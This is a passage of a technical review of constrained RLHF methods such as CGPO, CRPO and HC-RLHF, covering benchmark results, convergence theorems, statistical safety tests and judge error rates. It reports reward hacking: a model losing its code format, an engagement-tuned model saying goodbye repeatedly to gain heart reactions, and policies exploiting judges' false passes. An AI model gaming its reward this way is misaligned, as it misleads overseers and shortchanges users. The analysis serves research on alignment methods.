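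Some of the differences are too small to interpret. HumanEval has 164 problems, so CRPG's five-point lead over PPO with examples amounts to about eight problems. The paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

The engagement score has a different weakness. The researchers trained a predictor on users' likes and dislikes, then used it both to label the training pairs for the engagement reward model and to score the finished models. A high score shows that a model learned to produce responses that the predictor scores highly, but users may not like those responses as much.

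### PPO's collapse in coding

Without examples in the prompt, the PPO model solved one of the 164 HumanEval problems. Xu and colleagues describe this collapse as severe reward hacking. With four examples, the model solved 66 per cent. The gap suggests that it could still write correct programs but had stopped presenting them in a form that the test could parse.

This is an inference, since the paper prints none of the PPO model's failed programs, but other results support it. Before any preference training, the model scored 9 per cent on HumanEval without examples and 62 per cent with them, so it could already solve many of the problems it failed without a format to copy. CGPO's coding judge also extracts a block of code from the response and runs it, so a correct program in the wrong format fails. Xu and colleagues acknowledge these false failures and suggest that the failures could teach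 the model to follow instructions better.

Lost formatting is still a serious fault, because people seldom include four worked examples when they ask for a program. It could also result from reward hacking, if the reward model gave high scores to badly formatted answers. But formatting probably also explains much of CGPO's apparent gain. CRPG raised the HumanEval score from 15 to 76 per cent without examples, but only from 70 to 71 per cent with them. On MBPP the score rose from 51 to 63 per cent without examples and from 57 to 62 per cent with them, so CRPG may also have improved the programs somewhat.

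### Did the models satisfy the constraints?

On test prompts, none of the three models came close to meeting every constraint on every response. Even the best model got more than half of the MATH problems wrong, although correctness was one of the training constraints. A penalty cannot make a model give answers it is unable to find, and these problems were probably beyond the model's ability.

Safety is a better test because a model can always refuse. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, CRPG gave unsafe responses 5 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the warm-up model. Its rate of false refusals, measured on innocent prompts that sound dangerous, was 4 per cent, down from the warm-up model's 16.1 per cent. CODPO gave fewer unsafe responses than the warm-up model (1 per cent) but more false refusals (24 per cent). Only CRRAFT improved on the warm-up model in both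 respects, with 2 per cent unsafe responses and 12 per cent false refusals.

The rate of false refusals varied sixfold across the three optimisers, even though they used identical judges. If the judges had determined the balance between safety and helpfulness, all three should have reached roughly the same one. The optimiser and its settings evidently determined much of the trade-off, as they would with an ordinary weighted sum. The weights between tasks could also have affected it.

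Xu and colleagues measured safety violations with a different classifier from the judge used in training, so some of the failures may be disagreements between the two. They do not give the number of test prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a change from 3 to 5 per cent is more than noise. They also do not report how often responses passed the judges on the training prompts, so it is unclear whether CGPO satisfied its constraints even on those prompts.

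### Training without judges

The researchers repeated the CRPG run without any judges, changing nothing else. After about 180 steps, the coding scores without examples fell sharply, much as PPO's had. With four examples they rose, though by less than with the judges, and so did the mathematics scores. A model that was forgetting how to program should have got worse on both versions of the coding tests, so this result also favours the explanation that the model lost the format.

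This run is the most informative in the paper because coding collapsed even though the run still sorted prompts by task and used three reward models. Neither PPO nor its merged reward model can therefore be the sole cause. The helpfulness reward model scored the coding answers in this run, and splitting the prompts does not prevent a collapse when the reward model for a task is at fault.

However, the researchers removed all the judges at once and reported the effect on only four benchmarks, all for mathematics or coding. The results therefore support using the scripts that check answers and run programs, but provide no evidence about the language-model judges for safety, factual accuracy and false refusals.

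### The effect of the starting point

Another set of runs started CRPG from different models. Starting from the warm-up model gave better results than skipping DPO on every benchmark except GSM8K. The run that started from the fully trained DPO baseline scored higher at first but ended up no better than the others. Late in training, its scores fell on MATH, science questions, coding with examples and a measure of helpfulness.

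Running 3,000 steps of DPO before CGPO helped, but running 14,000 did not. Xu and colleagues suggest that long DPO training leaves a policy less able to explore. That would be a particular problem for CGPO, which learns little from a prompt when every sampled response fails. The result qualifies the abstract's description of CGPO as "plug-and-play".

### What did the splitting contribute?

Meta ran CGPO with and without judges but always split the prompts by task, so the effect of splitting is unknown. A later experiment at Meta shows that splitting does not prevent conflicts between tasks, but it doesn't measure whether splitting reduces them.

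In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B with CRRAFT and a variant of CGPO's framework. They used separate prompts and reward models for helpfulness, safety and "Love", the probability that a user would react to a message with a heart emoji. They describe no pass-or-fail judges. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on Love to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

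In live tests with at least a million prompts for each model, the two positive weights raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 and 28 per cent. Users react to only about one message in a thousand, so the larger gain is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 per cent, even though the Love reward applied only to its own prompts.

The model with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights. They suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high,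 which would restore the kind of gate their version left out.

To isolate the effect of splitting, Meta would need two more kinds of run:

| | With judges | Without judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts split by task | CGPO | The run without judges |
| Same rules for all prompts | Missing | Missing (PPO is the closest) |

The runs in the bottom row would use CRPG, start from the warm-up model, and train on the same prompts in the same proportions. They would score every response with the same weighted sum of the three calibrated rewards, and use the same KL limit and number of samples per prompt. In the run with judges, each judge would check every response it could. The false-refusal judge would also need the prompt to recognise justified refusals.

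The difference between the rows would then be the effect of splitting. Xu and colleagues argue that splitting helps by keeping contradictory goals apart. If they are right, splitting should mainly lower the rates of unsafe responses and false refusals, with less effect on mathematics. A further run could split the reward models and judges but keep the KL limit and sample count the same for every task, to show whether tailoring those two settings matters.

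Chaudhry (2026) used this kind of crossed design in *Is it RL or Data?* to test whether a gain came from the training method or the prompts. Chaudhry trained a four-billion-parameter model on a counting task with either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using three sets of prompts and three random seeds for each combination. Chaudhry also tried 27 settings for rejection sampling to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned baseline. GRPO did better on every set of prompts, by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. A test of splitting would need the same precautions.

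The amount of computing required may explain why nobody has done this at full size. Each of Han and colleagues' runs took 256 H100 GPUs one to two days, or about 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours. Running four versions with three seeds each would take roughly 70,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, before any tuning. An eight-billion-parameter model would need about a ninth of the computing for the same amount of training.

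### Later uses of CGPO

Researchers at Meta have since built other methods on CGPO. *Think Smarter not Harder* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that caps the average share of long answers a model gives to mathematics problems at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A short answer contains one solution, while a long one contains up to eight attempts and stops early once three of them give the same result.

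Without a reward model to rank the correct responses to each problem, CGPO would pick among them at random and could waste long answers on easy problems. Yu and colleagues instead estimate how much more often long answers are correct than short ones on each problem. For each batch, a standard solver then chooses which correct responses to train on, so that long answers are used on the problems where they help most without exceeding the cap. This enforces an average constraint without a multiplier or penalty.

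The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 51.3 per cent to 55.4 with the 50 per cent cap and 57.0 with the 75 per cent cap. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. With the 25 per cent cap, the model gave long answers to only 2 per cent of the easiest problems, as intended.

Yu and colleagues also report how well the constraint held during training, which Xu and colleagues left out. On the training prompts, the model kept to all three caps almost exactly. On the test prompts, it kept to the two lower caps, but with the 75 per cent cap it ended up giving long answers almost every time. The researchers attribute this to differences between the training and test problems, and suggest using more training prompts than their 10,000 or so.

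CGPO plays a smaller part in Zhao and colleagues' work on self-correction. They ran RAFT within the CGPO framework to drop problems with no correct sample. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.2 to 61.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.8 to 77.4 per cent for the 70B version. They did not compare training with and without CGPO's filter, so these gains are evidence for self-correction rather than for CGPO.

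Meta's researchers compared RAFT with a variant of RLOO, a policy-gradient method that learns from every response, including the failures. An eight-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 77.6 per cent on MATH500 after training with RAFT and 87.2 per cent after training with the RLOO variant. This agrees with Chaudhry's result and with CRPG's lead over CRRAFT in mathematics and coding. When a program can check the answers, learning from failures as well as successes seems to work better than imitating the successes alone.

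As of December 2026, no group outside Meta appears to have published a repeat of the five-task experiment. An exact repeat would require Meta's human-labelled safety data and the million user interactions used to build its engagement predictor. The mathematics and coding tasks use public problem sets, so other researchers could repeat those tasks. They could also read the failed programs to find out whether the model had stopped following the format or had lost the ability to solve the problems.

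## What the theorems guarantee

Xu and colleagues promise "theoretical guarantees" in the abstract of the CGPO paper, and they state one theorem, which covers CRPG, their policy-gradient optimiser. According to the theorem, enough updates bring CRPG as close as desired to the best policy that always passes the judges. But the theorem covers a simpler update than the one Meta ran, and it doesn't specify how many updates are needed. Researchers have proved more complete results for related methods, but those results also rest on assumptions that large language models only partly meet.

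### CGPO's theorem

Under CRPG, a passing response earns its calibrated reward and a failing one earns nothing. Let *J*(π) be the average of this gated reward, π_c the best policy among those that always pass, and π_t the policy after *t* updates. The theorem gives two bounds:

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\pi_t) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(t)}\right), \qquad P_{\pi_t}(\text{fail}) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(t)}\right)$$

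The shortfall in reward and the failure rate both shrink towards zero, but the theorem doesn't specify the polynomial poly(*t*) or the constant in the *O*. A bound on the failure rate of either 10/*t* or 1,000/√*t* would fit the theorem. After the 600 steps of Meta's experiment, 10/*t* is 1.7 per cent, but 1,000/√*t* is about 41, which rules nothing out because a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy with the highest gated reward always passes. If the policy can be any distribution, this holds whenever every prompt has a passing response. It can fail for a network of limited size, as in the earlier example where passing 80 per cent of the time earned more reward than always passing. They also make "a few mild assumptions", but don't list them or give a proof alongside the theorem.

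When the policy can be any distribution, the limit on failures follows from the limit on lost reward. Suppose the best passing response to every prompt has a calibrated reward of at least *m*. Each failure then costs at least *m*, so

$$P_{\pi_t}(\text{fail}) \le \frac{J(\pi_c) - J(\pi_t)}{m}$$

A shortfall of 0.01 means that at most 2 per cent of responses fail if *m* = 0.5, and at most 20 per cent if *m* = 0.05.

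A small example makes a polynomial rate plausible and shows how much the hidden constant matters. Suppose there is one prompt, the policy has a single adjustable number (its log-odds of passing), a pass earns 0.5, and each update adds the exact gradient. A policy that starts by passing 10 per cent of the time needs about 27 updates to reach 50 per cent. Starting from 0.1 per cent takes about 2,000 updates, and starting from one in a million takes about two million. From 50 per cent, it takes about 215 more updates to cut failures to 1 per cent, and about 2,000 to cut them to 0.1 per cent. The failure rate eventually falls as 1/*t*, but only after a delay that depends on the starting policy.

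The update Meta ran also shrinks the reward as the policy drifts from the reference, which can make the theorem's conclusion false. In the earlier example, where the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate would not fall below about 85 per cent however long training ran.

The theorem covers only a single task, and it does not cover CODPO or CRRAFT. The abstract claims that CGPO reaches a Pareto-optimal point across many objectives, where no objective could improve without another getting worse. The theorem does not establish this for a weighted sum of gradients from five tasks.

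### The earlier proof for CRPO

Tengyu Xu, the first author of the CGPO paper, had already worked on a similar result with its assumptions set out. Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, studied control problems in which each average cost has a limit. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimisation, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's average reward and average costs.
2. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, save the policy as a candidate and update it to raise the reward.
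3. Otherwise, choose a cost that is too high and update the policy to lower it, ignoring the reward.

At the end, CRPO returns one of the saved candidates at random.

Their first theorem covers a policy stored as a table, with a separate number for every action in every situation. After *T* updates, with high probability, the expected loss of reward and the expected excess of each cost over its limit are both at most a constant times

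$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}$$

Here |𝒮| is the number of situations, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and γ sets how much later rewards count. When a model gives just one response, there are no later rewards and the γ term drops out.

Halving the error takes four times as many updates, which is manageable, but the table is too large to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses to a single prompt. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would stay above 1 until *T* reached about 10⁴⁷.

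The second theorem replaces the table with a two-layer neural network. Its bound does not depend on the number of actions but instead includes an error roughly proportional to *m*^(−1/8), where *m* is now the width of the network. Halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. The tolerance in the theorem also contains a term proportional to *m*/√*T*, so the wider network would need 65,536 times as many updates to keep this term the same. Modern language models have dozens of layers, and neither theorem covers them.

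CRPO shows that a method without multipliers can reach a constrained optimum, and its rate of 1/√*T* is one over a polynomial in the loose sense of CGPO's theorem. The two methods' constraints are the same if a failing response has cost 1, a passing one has cost 0 and the limit is zero, because CRPO's average cost is then CGPO's failure rate.

CRPO's proof does not transfer to CGPO, because it depends on switching between objectives. Whenever there are too many failures, CRPO stops optimising reward until it has reduced them. CGPO always optimises the gated reward, in which improving the responses that pass can make up for some failures. CRPO's theorems also use the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. They apply to a policy chosen at random from a set of candidates rather than to the last one.

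Xu, Lang and Lan tested CRPO on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-link arm, with two constraints on each. Across ten seeds, CRPO kept the costs close to their limits. A primal-dual method with a carefully tuned multiplier step over- or under-enforced the constraints and earned less reward. This gives some support to Meta's claim that primal methods are easier to tune, though neither task resembles training a language model.

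### Strong duality and Slater's condition

Proofs about multipliers usually begin with the function *D*(λ), the highest value the Lagrangian can take for a given λ ≥ 0. A feasible policy has average safety of at least *b*, so the Lagrangian adds a nonnegative term, λ(E[*g*] − *b*), to its objective. *D*(λ) is therefore at least as high as the objective of every feasible policy. This makes the lowest value of *D* an upper bound on their objectives, and strong duality means the best feasible policy reaches it.

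Developers can also use the ceiling to check training. In the three-response example with a threshold of 0.6, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, always giving the careful answer is feasible and has an objective of 0.19 after the KL penalty. *D*(1) is 0.38, so no feasible policy can beat this one by more than 0.19. For a language model, a developer has to estimate *D* from sampled responses, and the estimate will tend to be too low if the sample misses rare responses with very high scores.

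Strong duality follows from two properties of the problem, the first of which is convexity. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two policies answers each prompt. The mixture's average reward and average safety are halfway between those of the two policies, and its KL divergence is at most halfway. If both policies meet the threshold, so does the mixture, and its objective is at least the average of theirs. Among policies that meet the threshold, a policy that no small change can improve is therefore optimal.

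The other property is Slater's condition, that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Huang and colleagues assume it, as do Li and colleagues. The room to spare also limits the multiplier. If *F* is the objective including the KL penalty, π* is the constrained optimum, and a policy π̃ beats the threshold by ξ, then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{F(\pi^*) - F(\tilde\pi)}{\xi}$$

In the example, always refusing exceeds the threshold by 0.4 and has an objective of −0.110, while the optimum is 0.375, so the multiplier can be at most 1.21. Its true value is 1.04. If the threshold were 1, only a policy that always refused would meet it, and only exactly, and no finite multiplier would produce that policy. RePO's theorem requires an unlimited λ for the same reason.

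### From distributions to networks

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. For example, a network might have two parameters, *u* and *v*, with its log-odds of refusing a dangerous prompt equal to *u* × *v*. It refuses 99.99 per cent of the time at both (3, 3) and (−3, −3), but only half the time at their midpoint, (0, 0). The problem is no longer convex, because two settings can meet a 95 per cent threshold while their average fails it.

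*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), a paper on training language models to write database queries, points out that *D* is still convex in λ. For any one policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and *D* is the maximum of these lines, which is always convex. This makes λ easy to adjust once *D* is known. But computing *D* at even one λ requires finding the best network for that λ, which is the same non-convex problem as before.

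There can also be a gap between the ceiling and the reward of the best feasible network. Suppose, as before, that a network can give only one response to the prompt, there is no KL penalty, and the threshold is 0.6. The best feasible choice is the careful answer, with a reward of 0.3. The lowest value of *D* is 0.4, at λ = 1, because *D* does not account for the network's inability to mix full answers with refusals. *ConstrainedSQL* shows that the size of such a gap depends mainly on how closely the network can match arbitrary distributions. If it can match all of them, the gap is zero.

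Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, prove such results for alignment. Their method maximises the Lagrangian for the current λ before each change to λ, whereas Safe RLHF makes only a small policy update. They bound the difference between the best value over all distributions and the lowest value of *D* for the network. They also bound how far the trained policy can fall short, on reward and on the constraints, when λ is nearly optimal. Together, these bounds show that the method can find a policy that is optimal except for the parametrisation gap, which is the loss from using a network instead of arbitrary distributions.

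In the three-response example, fully optimising the policy in each round moves average safety smoothly towards the threshold if the multiplier step is small enough. When λ starts at 0.9 and the step is 0.25, average safety in the first four rounds is 0.31, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.57. With a step of 1, it swings from 0.31 to 0.83, then to 0.42 and 0.76.

Each of these rounds is a complete fine-tuning run. Li and colleagues object to the computation this takes, and add that the policy stage is still non-convex, so training solves it only approximately. Any guarantee for the finished model then depends on how good that approximation is, which is hard to measure.

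### Convergence of the last policy

Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the last policy that didn't require full optimisation in every round. To explain why ordinary alternating updates can fail, they use a game in which one player chooses *x* to raise the product *xy* and the other chooses *y* to lower it. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution, (0, 0), and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5 per cent per step and 64 per cent over 100 steps.

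Their remedy, an optimistic update, anticipates where the gradient is heading. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier moves according to

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

where *g*_t is the current gradient and *g*_(t−1) the previous one. Suppose the average cost was 0.3 above its limit in the last round and is 0.2 above it now. An ordinary update would use 0.2, while the optimistic update uses 0.1 because the violation is already shrinking. The multiplier rises less, and so overshoots less.

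When the policy can be any distribution, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \|\lambda^* - \lambda_t\|^2 \le C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

The last policy and its multipliers converge geometrically to the correct values, with the error bound multiplied by ρ at each step. The bound halves every 69 steps at ρ = 0.99 and every 6,931 steps at ρ = 0.9999. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference policy that gives every possible response a probability of at least some *p*_min. A softmax satisfies the last condition, but with 10⁴⁷ possible responses, *p*_min can be at most 10⁻⁴⁷.

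For a network, the theorems guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The bound gains a term equal to the error from each inexact update multiplied by a factor that approaches 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 at ρ = 0.99. The result requires that some policy the network can represent beats every threshold by a margin, and that small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the log-probabilities.

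The extra term may not capture everything that goes wrong in a real network. Li and colleagues' measure of inexactness covers sampling noise and numerical error in computing a natural-gradient step. They show that, for a policy stored as a table, this step matches the ideal step over distributions. For a transformer, the two steps can differ even when computed exactly, and larger batches would not remove that difference.

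Their example has one prompt and two responses. One response has reward 1 and must appear at most 30 per cent of the time, and the reference policy already gives it exactly that often. With step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier λ, the ordinary method never converges, while the optimistic one does. However, the ordinary method's failure depends on those settings. Close to the solution the updates are nearly linear, and in that approximation simultaneous updates converge if the multiplier step is below about 0.24. The updates also converge at 0.6 if the λ update uses the new policy instead of the old one.

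When Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, they made a similar choice, deliberately using steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and had better average helpfulness and safety scores. This shows that it tolerates poor settings, but a comparison with a well-tuned ordinary method would better show its value in practice. The theorem also does not strictly cover the algorithm they ran, because the experiment used PPO and applied the prediction only to the multiplier.

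### What a test on unseen prompts can establish

The results so far are about whether an algorithm solves the optimisation problem it is given. Statistical guarantees are about what can be inferred about untested prompts from a limited set of examples. A guarantee from testing a finished model doesn't require a theory of how it was trained.

Suppose a model fails at rate *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Lower rates need proportionally more trials:

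| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure in the 1,000 trials raises the limit from 0.30 to 0.47 per cent. The calculation assumes that the developer draws the prompts at random from those the model will receive, so a thousand rewordings of ten questions would reveal much less about the failure rate.

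The number of models the developer tests also matters. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result. If the developer tests 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one has a clean result is 64 per cent. A developer who uses test results to choose among checkpoints therefore needs fresh prompts for the final check.

### A method that can reject its own model

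*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate model on the rest, and then tests the candidate on the held-out prompts. If the candidate does not pass, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

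The test looks at the average cost. If *m* responses have an average cost *c̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the candidate passes when

$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

Here τ is the limit, δ is the permitted chance of error, and *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution. The printed algorithm omits τ from the test, which makes no difference when the limit is zero. If δ = 0.1, τ = 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10, then with 4,000 responses the left side is −0.3 and the candidate passes. With only 100 responses, the left side is 0.8 and the same candidate fails for lack of evidence.

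A candidate that barely met the limit in training would often fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. With a batch of 128 and 4,000 test responses, the paper's formula gives a multiple of about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10, the average cost in training must be about 5 below the limit.

The theorem guarantees that the method has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. It assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples unless rare responses have very large costs. Hoeffding's inequality removes this assumption but requires bounded costs and a wider margin. With 4,000 responses and costs between −20 and 20, the margin grows from 0.2 to about 0.7.

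This guarantee is useful, but it limits how often the whole procedure ends in an unsafe model, not how often a model that passed is unsafe. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, up to 10 per cent could pass, and all of those would be unsafe. If a developer trained another such candidate after each rejection and tested it on new data, the chance of one passing within ten attempts could be 65 per cent.

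"Safe" also means only that the average cost is low enough. In the example with an average of −0.5, about 48 per cent of responses would have positive costs if the costs were normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that give Safe RLHF's cost a meaningful zero. They treat costs above zero as harmful, but without those terms a limit of zero has no fixed connection with harm.

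The guarantee was tested in 30 runs of HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, this result puts the failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

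In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B with five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's response for 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29. Pessimistic training in effect sets a stricter limit, so Safe RLHF might have closed much of the gap if the researchers had lowered its limit by the same amount.

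### Learning the scores from limited data

HC-RLHF takes the cost model as given, but that model is estimated from a finite number of human comparisons. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work out how errors in the estimate affect the constrained problem. In their setting, two groups of people compare the same pairs of responses, and the aim is to maximise the main group's average score while keeping the protected group's average above a minimum.

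They assume that each group's true score is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the response, and that no score is larger than *B* in either direction. The error in the estimated scores then shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_B}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}, \qquad \gamma_B = \frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}}$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons halve the error. The factor γ_B arises because comparisons reveal little about the size of a difference when nearly everyone prefers the same response. Raising *B* from 1 to 3 cuts γ_B from 0.105 to 0.0025, and the bound then needs about 1,800 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

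One result lets a developer check Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare, instead of assuming it. The check uses the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated score for the protected group. If that policy's estimated average score, minus the margin of error, is above the required minimum, the condition holds with high probability. With an estimate of 0.8, a minimum of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the room to spare is at least 0.1. If the margin is 0.4, the check is inconclusive.

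Latham and Moharrami then solve for the multiplier using the estimated scores, and bound how far the resulting policy can violate the true constraint. A more conservative variant certifies that the policy is feasible. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the average over a fixed set of prompts, not individual prompts or responses, and does not hold if the prompts change. It also requires computing the closed-form policy exactly, which is manageable when choosing from a short list of responses but not when a model can write anything.

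The known features could come from a frozen neural network, with only the weights on top learned from comparisons. Reward models usually train all their layers together, and the bound does not automatically cover those models. More data also does not help if the true scores are not a weighted sum of the features.

### Do the premises hold?

A policy that satisfies a safety constraint alone is easy to find, since a model can refuse everything. Several constraints together may be impossible to satisfy. If 10 per cent of prompts are harmful, for example, no model can refuse all of them and also refuse less than 5 per cent of prompts overall. For correctness constraints, Slater's condition can hold over all distributions even when no amount of training would make the network satisfy them, because a distribution that always gives the right answer to a mathematics problem exists in theory. The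 relevant version of the condition is the one Li and colleagues use for networks, which is much harder to verify. HC-RLHF does not need the condition to hold, because it can return no policy.

A safety guarantee does not have to rely entirely on training reaching the optimum, because a developer can test a poorly trained model directly. If the model passes, the only loss is some helpfulness. But CGPO's theorem limits failures only if training converges. Meta's trained models failed often on competition mathematics, which suggests how far a real run can be from the limit the theorem describes.

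All the statistical results require the prompts in use to resemble the prompts in the test, and small differences can invalidate them. Suppose 10 per cent of test prompts are harmful, with an average cost of 5, and the rest average −3, giving an overall average of −2.2. If the share of harmful prompts rises to 40 per cent, the overall average becomes 0.2, and the model violates a limit of zero even though it has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a stationary distribution of prompts.

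Attackers change the distribution of prompts on purpose. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure implies a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But by the same calculation, at a rate of 0.3 per cent, someone who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and someone who searches cleverly should need fewer.

These theorems guarantee success only as measured by the scores used. Latham and Moharrami allow for the noise in a finite set of comparisons, but none of the results protects against a judge or cost model that is consistently wrong.

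### The models in between

Several of the bounds hold after every update, so they formally cover models during training, but they guarantee little about the early ones. CGPO's limit on failures can start above 100 per cent. Li and colleagues bound the distance to the optimum, but a policy close to the optimum can still break a constraint. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows average safety to differ from the optimum's by as much as 0.2. When the best policy only just meets the threshold, every earlier policy could fall slightly short. Training with a stricter threshold would eventually remove that shortfall, but would not prevent it in the first updates.

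CRPO allows violations during training, then excludes the violating policies from its candidates. HC-RLHF tests only the finished candidate. Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 algorithm for control problems, comes closer to guaranteeing behaviour throughout training, because its bound on how far a policy can exceed a limit applies to every update. However, the language-model methods here use different updates.

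In most fine-tuning this omission is harmless, because the intermediate models' responses go only to reward models and judges. It matters if the model can run code on outside systems or talk to real users while still learning. A violation then has consequences before any final test, and preventing it requires checking each response or action before it takes effect.

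## When the judges are wrong

When a judge enforces a constraint, training favours the responses that pass, whether or not they have the property the judge is meant to detect. A judge can reject an acceptable response (a false fail) or accept one that violates the constraint (a false pass).

False fails can make it impossible to meet CGPO's stated requirement that every response passes. If a judge rejects 2 per cent of acceptable responses at random, even a perfect policy passes only 98 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent with three such judges. A method that learned a multiplier to enforce a 99 per cent pass rate would keep raising the multiplier forever. CGPO's gate works better here because random false fails cut the average reward of every acceptable response by the same proportion, so the policy still learns to prefer the same responses.

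False passes are usually more harmful, because a violation that passes earns its full reward.

### One thousand responses

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses and 50 of them violate a constraint. The judge misses 10 per cent of the violations and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the acceptable responses:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Violating | 5 | 45 | 50 |

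Of the 907.5 responses that pass, 5 are violations, or 0.55 per cent. That is much lower than the original 5 per cent, but the rate depends on the prompts. If half the responses to a set of adversarial prompts were violations, 9.5 per cent of the responses that passed the same judge would be violations.

Training can then raise the share if the judge repeats its mistakes. In the three-response example, the dangerous full answer has a reward of 1 and the careful answer 0.3. If the judge made a fresh random decision each time, the full answer would pass one time in ten and earn 0.1 on average, while the careful answer would earn 0.285, so training would favour the careful answer. But CGPO's language-model judges always return the more likely verdict, so a response they wrongly pass once will pass every time and keep its full reward.

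Suppose the policy learns to give only responses that the judge passes and reweights them by reward, as in the exact solution for a per-response constraint. With β = 0.1, if a violation that the judge misses has a reward 0.3 higher than the acceptable responses, its probability relative to theirs rises about 20-fold. Violations then make up 10 per cent of all responses, twice the share before training. With a reward gap of 0.7, as in the three-response example, they make up 86 per cent. The judge passes every response in both cases, so the pass rate doesn't show the increase in violations.

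### Rules and language models as judges

CGPO's mathematics judge compares the answer in the last sentence of a response with a stored answer. Like the coding judge, it rejects correct answers that are in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues again defend this as a way to teach the model to follow instructions. They give no error rates in their description of the judges.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that the errors made by answer-matching rules are mostly false fails. On the MATH-500 problems, one rule-based checker had a false-fail rate of 10.4 per cent and no false passes, while a language-model judge had rates of 16.2 per cent for false fails and 33.6 per cent for false passes. Small details of a rule can matter a lot. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2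 per cent of the same correct answers, each rewritten in an equivalent form.

A policy can learn to avoid some false fails, which partly supports Xu and colleagues' defence. In one experiment, a checker rejected answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese. This also shows that a faulty rule may lead a policy to learn behaviour the developer didn't want. Until the policy adapts, training discards correct answers that may be rare. In another study in the survey, fixing a rule's false fails raised final accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent.

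Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs that pass a few tests. The original tests for the MBPP problems accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of the disputed programs were wrong. Training on the weak tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The policy apparently learned no general way to write wrong programs that pass.

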